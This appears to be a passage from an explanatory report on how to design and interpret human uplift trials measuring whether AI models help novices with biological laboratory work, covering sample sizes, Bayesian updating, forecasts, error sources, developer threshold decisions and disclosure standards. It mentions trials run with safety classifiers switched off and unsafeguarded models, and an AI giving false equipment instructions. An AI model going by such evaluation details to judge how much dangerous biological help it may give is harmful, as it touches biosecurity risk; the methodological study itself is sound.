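Romero-Severson and colleagues think that uplift studies should not seek statistical power. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather researchers record how people use AI, which mistakes they make at each stage, and where the advice goes wrong. They consider these observations as important as the success rates. In their view, regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer and would learn more from knowing how uplift happens.

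Some useful findings need no statistics. When the AI told volunteers at Los Alamos to press buttons that did not exist, a few cases were enough to show that it could give false instructions about equipment. The team drew a possible safeguard from these cases, which is for a model to refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. The reanalysis of Active Site's cloning task is an even better example, because it showed how many participants had the wrong plan, which could not be learned from the success rates alone.

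But description can't show how much difference AI made. If an observer sees someone with AI contaminate a sample, the observer can't tell whether that person would have done the same without AI. If participants in the AI arm make fewer such mistakes, a statistical test is needed to assess whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Variation between people makes this harder, but that is a reason to randomise and recruit more participants rather than give up on testing. Without a comparison, a vivid story about one unusually capable participant could easily have too much influence.

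Some uses of these studies probably do require a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI described its 2024 study as a potential "tripwire", a signal that a model needs more caution and testing. Someone has to decide which results count as that signal, even if they use an interval or a probability instead of a p-value.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the sample size for a significance threshold of 0.005 or stricter, because early results in a new field can set precedents and researchers have many opportunities to choose an analysis that favours a particular answer. Without better information, it recommends planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. For a continuous measure such as a score, a two-sided test with 80% power would then require roughly 170 to 300 people per arm. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6%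 to 12.3% at the same threshold would require about 680 per arm, more than twice as many as the one-sided 5% test.

No wet-lab study has come close to that size, and few organisations could pay for one. Applying the recommendation strictly would prevent most trials from making any new claim. It might be better used as a reason to treat a single trial as provisional and to combine several. Separate teams that used the same tasks and scoring could pool their results, so no one laboratory would have to accommodate a thousand novices.

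A large randomised trial with detailed records would satisfy most of what both sides want. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also asks researchers to collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect came about. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are more informative and suggest running one or more, possibly through a consortium. They would use the results to find where uplift occurs and then build computer-based tests of those points for later models.

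They differ more on how to choose the number of participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of people in the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the probability that an actor gives up after a failure. For a dedicated actor with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. Their aim is to detect successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time.

A sample of 100 is too small even for that aim. If each person has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success among 100 people is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising it to 95% requires about 300 people. One success would not show uplift either, because the internet arm might have produced one too. If success without AI is impossible, the AI arm needs at least five successes against none for a significant result on Fisher's exact test. At a 1% success rate, a trial needs about 670 people in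 each arm to have an 80% chance of five or more successes in the AI arm.

The rule also treats the chance of giving up as if it were the chance of success, but a persistent actor may succeed often or never, depending on the task. For an actor with a 50% chance of giving up after each failure, the rule recommends an AI arm of two people, which is too few to learn how people use AI. It would be better to reflect persistence in the number of attempts a study allows, and to base the sample size on how rare an outcome, or how small a difference, the researchers need to detect.

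## Moving from a study result to a claim about real capability

A trial tests only one combination of AI models, users, tasks, working time and comparison group, however many people take part. A bounded claim names all five along with the result. For the Active Site trial, such a claim could be that among 153 novices in one equipped laboratory, those with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 succeeded at cell culture 1.25 times as often over eight weeks as those with the internet but no AI (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.62). This claim would remain true even if a better model or a longer deadline made it less useful.

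"AI gives no uplift" and "AI gives uplift" both leave out all five limits, and people could defend either claim with the same trial. The AI arm completed the core sequence slightly less often but led at 21 of 22 steps. Anyone who concludes that AI gives no uplift is mistaking a result compatible with a doubling for a measurement of zero. "AI gives uplift" could mean anything from a small gain at one bench task to the ability to make a virus.

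Even careful authors sometimes leave out qualifications when they summarize their results. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". The AI arm passed sooner, but the difference in success rates among all participants was not significant. In its summary for general readers, Active Site puts the effect for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the pooled model, which includes evidence from other tasks. The counts for the core sequence alone give a much wider interval. A bounded claim should therefore also name the analysis it is based on.

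A claim about the target task needs assumptions that the trial did not test. Writing them as conditions is clearest, and it lets readers dispute an assumption without disputing the trial. For example, if AI helps with the dangerous procedure about as much as with the trial's tasks, and if the novice already has a laboratory and materials, then the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple the novice's chance of success.

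### How far a non-significant result should change beliefs

A non-significant result is evidence against a large effect, but in a trial with low power it is weak evidence. Take someone who, before the Active Site trial, thought two possibilities equally likely: AI doubles the odds of completing the core sequence, or it makes no difference. Hong and colleagues put the power to detect a doubling at 36%, so the trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the result would be non-significant 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of a doubling:

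(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40

This person should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%. If the study had had 90% power, the same result would have lowered that probability to about 10%. These probabilities also depend on what the person believed before seeing the result.

| Belief in a doubling before the trial | After a non-significant result at 36% power | After a non-significant result at 90% power |
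|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 73% | 30% |

The full data are more informative than the fact that a result was non-significant. Nine people completed the core sequence, four of them in the AI arm. That split is about 0.42 times as likely if AI doubled the odds of success as it is if AI made no difference. It lowers a 50% starting belief that AI doubled the odds to about 30%, whereas knowing only that the result was non-significant would lower it to about 40%. The cell culture result was also non-significant, but its counts are about four times as likely if AI doubled the odds as they are if it had no effect, so they would raise the same starting belief to about 80%.

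Considering only two possibilities also distorts the answer, because a modest benefit is more plausible than either. Suppose someone gives equal weight to no effect, a 50% increase in the odds and a doubling of the odds. After seeing the counts for the core sequence, they should revise these probabilities to about 48%, 32% and 20%. Their confidence that AI helps would fall from two-thirds to about 52%.

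### What forecasters expected and how they reacted

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the results came out show what people believed, and they cover both the AI arm and the internet arm.

| | Internet arm | AI arm | Ratio of the two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
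| Observed in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the observed success rates, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed. Still, someone can badly misjudge how hard a task is for beginners and have a reasonable idea of how much AI helps with it.

The forecast for the AI arm was far too high, as were the trial's own planning assumptions, but the ratio of 2.3 that the forecast implied is inside the trial's interval. Forecasters therefore had good reason to lower their estimates of what novices can do with AI, but less reason to abandon the idea that AI helps.

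Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered a second survey, having learned the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

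Forecasters changed their views of novices' ability to recover a virus in a laboratory considerably more than their views of outbreak risk. This makes sense because a large outbreak requires much more than bench skill, and the outbreak question also covered laboratory accidents. Similarly, when asked about a hypothetical repeat trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they raised their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk. Estimates were also much closer together in the second survey, but forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so the trial may not explain all of the agreement.

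The forecasters expected slow progress, with a median forecast that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These figures may be too low because the forecasters did not yet know that many of the cloning failures began with wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer give that advice.

### Sources of error and their directions

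Forecasters also had to judge how much the trial's conditions differ from those a real actor would face. The table below lists the main sources of error, with the Active Site trial as the example.

| Source of error | Success rates, as a guide to a real actor | Measured benefit of AI | Is the size known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few successes | Too high or too low | Too high or too low | Yes, from the confidence intervals |
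| AI use in the internet arm | Too high in that arm | Too low | Roughly, from a survey |
| Weak use of AI | Too low in the AI arm | Too low | No |
| Models since replaced | Too low in the AI arm | Probably too low | Only for one planning decision |
| No human help allowed | Too low | Probably too high | No |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Too high for users of the public product | Too high for the same users | No |
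| Limited working time | Too low | Too high if AI mainly saves time | No |
| Able, educated participants | Too high for the general public | Unclear | Roughly, for cell culture |
| Weaker motivation than a determined actor's | Too low | Unclear | No |
| Omitted steps and simpler tasks | Too high | Unclear | No |

A confidence interval covers only the error in the first row. Counting the rows in each direction doesn't show which way the overall error runs, since one large error can outweigh several small ones.

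When a trial has two opposing errors, researchers may know the direction of each but not whether the trial overstated or understated AI's benefit. Suppose a trial measures a risk ratio of 1.5. The researchers think that participants used AI badly, and that skilled users would have had a ratio 1.1 to 2 times as high. They also think that the ban on human help exaggerated the benefit, so the ratio should be multiplied by 0.5 to 0.9. Together, the corrections multiply the measured ratio by anything from 0.55 (1.1 × 0.5) to 1.8 (2 × 0.9), so the true ratio could be as low as 0.83 or as high as 2.7.

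Nothing in the data makes the middle of each range more likely than the other values, so the fact that the errors cancel out at the midpoints is not evidence that 1.5 was about right. Adding an AI arm with much better training could narrow the range. If the first correction turned out to be only about 1.2, the combined correction would lie between 0.6 and 1.08, and the trial would more likely have overstated the benefit.

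Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, wrote in February 2026 in the account published by METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. For safety testing, he worries more about underestimates. He calls trials "first among equals" within a wider body of evidence.

### How developers use uplift evidence

AI developers make release decisions before anyone has resolved these uncertainties. Their safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The evidence for these decisions has rarely included human trials. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that, of seven developers, only Anthropic had reported one. The institute seems to have counted only recent model reports, since OpenAI had published its study of written answers the year before.

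In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 combined trials of this kind with expert testing and sets of questions. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so it released the model with the safeguards that threshold requires. By the same standard, the main Active Site result would not justify dropping safeguards, because it does not rule out a doubling.

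Anthropic's later decisions use two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a February 2026 policy change that gave less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to an overall judgment of risk. A companion summary, *CB Threat Models*, covers the decision that the model had not reached CB-2. The evidence included an uplift trial in which no participant wrote a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted and credibly executable. If 30 people took part, for example, a count of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Like the earlier trial, this one tested plans rather than laboratory work.

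Anthropic then reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The two versions require different evidence, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. An uplift study could show how much a model helps a team, but showing that it can replace a leading specialist would require comparing a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist.

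A model can therefore provide a great deal of uplift without reaching the threshold. According to *claude fable 5*, a repost of the system card's summary, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. The following month, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It considered the uplift from the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, the group most like the novices in a wet-lab trial, but said that this was uncertain.

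OpenAI has relied more on benchmarks. The biology evaluations listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) are question sets and prediction tasks, and none is a trial with human users. OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capability "High", one level below the top. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 78.3% of the questions on a biorisk knowledge test, just below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, the score rose to 85.0%.

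The adjustment is sensible because GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), refused three times as many questions and scored only 63.3%. With the adjustment, the threshold decision concerns what the model may know rather than what a person could get from it, which an uplift trial would measure. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests cover specific capabilities and do not fully assess the ability to cause biological harm.

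In November 2026, OpenAI reported a test that resembles a wet-lab proxy task but has no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to plan and carry out work on three harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. The work would take several weeks in reality, and the simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility. A good score would show that the model can manage the simulated work, but not how much better a person would do with its help. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift.

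### The case for a trial every six months

Developers favour benchmarks partly because they are fast. Righetti accepts that a long trial before every release is infeasible. He proposes running trials about every six months, and more often over time, alongside the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. Developers could use the trials to check whether benchmark scores still indicate what people can do with AI. A high score would be less alarming if scores had risen sharply while novices in a trial did no better. If novices suddenly did much better, developers would know to take the next rise in scores more seriously.

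He argues that a shortage of people who can run such a trial, especially on the operational side, is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and he puts the cost at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark, but he points out that models now beat most new ones within months. He has an interest in the proposal because he co-authored the trial, and his post also advertises jobs at Active Site, but the cost comparison is still useful.

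Two trials a year at the old price would cost $3.8 million, but each would have low power to detect a doubling of the odds. Researchers could partly make up for this by combining the internet arms of successive trials, if the tasks and participants stayed similar. The AI arms would be harder to combine because the models would differ. Righetti notes that it is easy to give existing participants another model to use, but this gives a result for the whole set of models rather than for each one.

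Checking benchmarks against trials would also take time. After three years there would be six trials, and with so few, the correlation between benchmark scores and uplift would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Before then, the trials could reveal a large mismatch but would provide little evidence of how closely the two measures track each other.

The proposal depends on release decisions being meaningfully reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model's weights. Righetti adds that the plan fails if the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away. The delay could be considerable even for a model on a company's servers. The Active Site trial took nearly eight months from its first session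 to publication, so at that pace the next trial would begin before the previous one's results were published.

He therefore wants companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent filters for dangerous requests probably took months to develop. He also wants them to consider in advance which results would require stronger protection. That would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

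### What authors should disclose

Outsiders can check a threshold decision only if they know how the researchers got the evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what developers should disclose about benchmark results and gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies in an appendix. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) overlaps with it a good deal and contains 33 guidelines for trials with human participants.

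| Subject | *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for | *Principles and Guidelines* asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The threat model, and which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability | The population and setting, and where the findings do not apply |
| AI access | Exact model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods | Actual AI use in each arm, including rule-breaking |
| People | Who provided the human baseline and how the researchers recruited them | Entry rules, exclusions with reasons, and the method of random assignment |
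| Precision | Number of test runs and a measure of uncertainty | Exact p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals |
| Interpretation | What would disprove the conclusion, and any notable disagreements | Departures from the registered plan, and what size of effect matters in practice |

STREAM also recommends reporting how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, because staff often work under intense commercial pressure. If publishing a detail could help someone cause harm, STREAM recommends giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. This would be especially useful for trials in which people write attack plans, since outsiders can't judge the grading without knowing something about the plans.

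The Active Site trial meets many of the guidelines. Its statistician took random numbers from a public source, using times the team had registered beforehand, so outsiders can verify that nobody rearranged the groups. Hong and colleagues also disclose that two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI companies), each had a representative on the advisory board. The funders advised on some aspects of the design but had no authority over it. Under the guidelines, authors who change a measure partway through should report the results under both versions, and the same reasoning applies to the lowered pass mark for virus production.

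Disclosure is only the first of four levels in *Principles and Guidelines*. At the second, researchers share their data and materials, and at the third, an independent party verifies them. The fourth is repeatability, which covers rerunning the same analysis, trying a different analysis on the same data, and running a new study. Rodriguez and colleagues tried a different analysis on the data from the cloning task. Their reanalysis did not change the success rates, but it considerably changed the explanation for them.

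Following either document doesn't guarantee a good study. STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself, and *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its advice improves research. Of the items STREAM requests, a statement of what would disprove the conclusion may be the hardest to provide. Even if OpenAI disclosed every detail of its simulated laboratory test, readers couldn't tell what score would have led to a different decision unless OpenAI also set a threshold.
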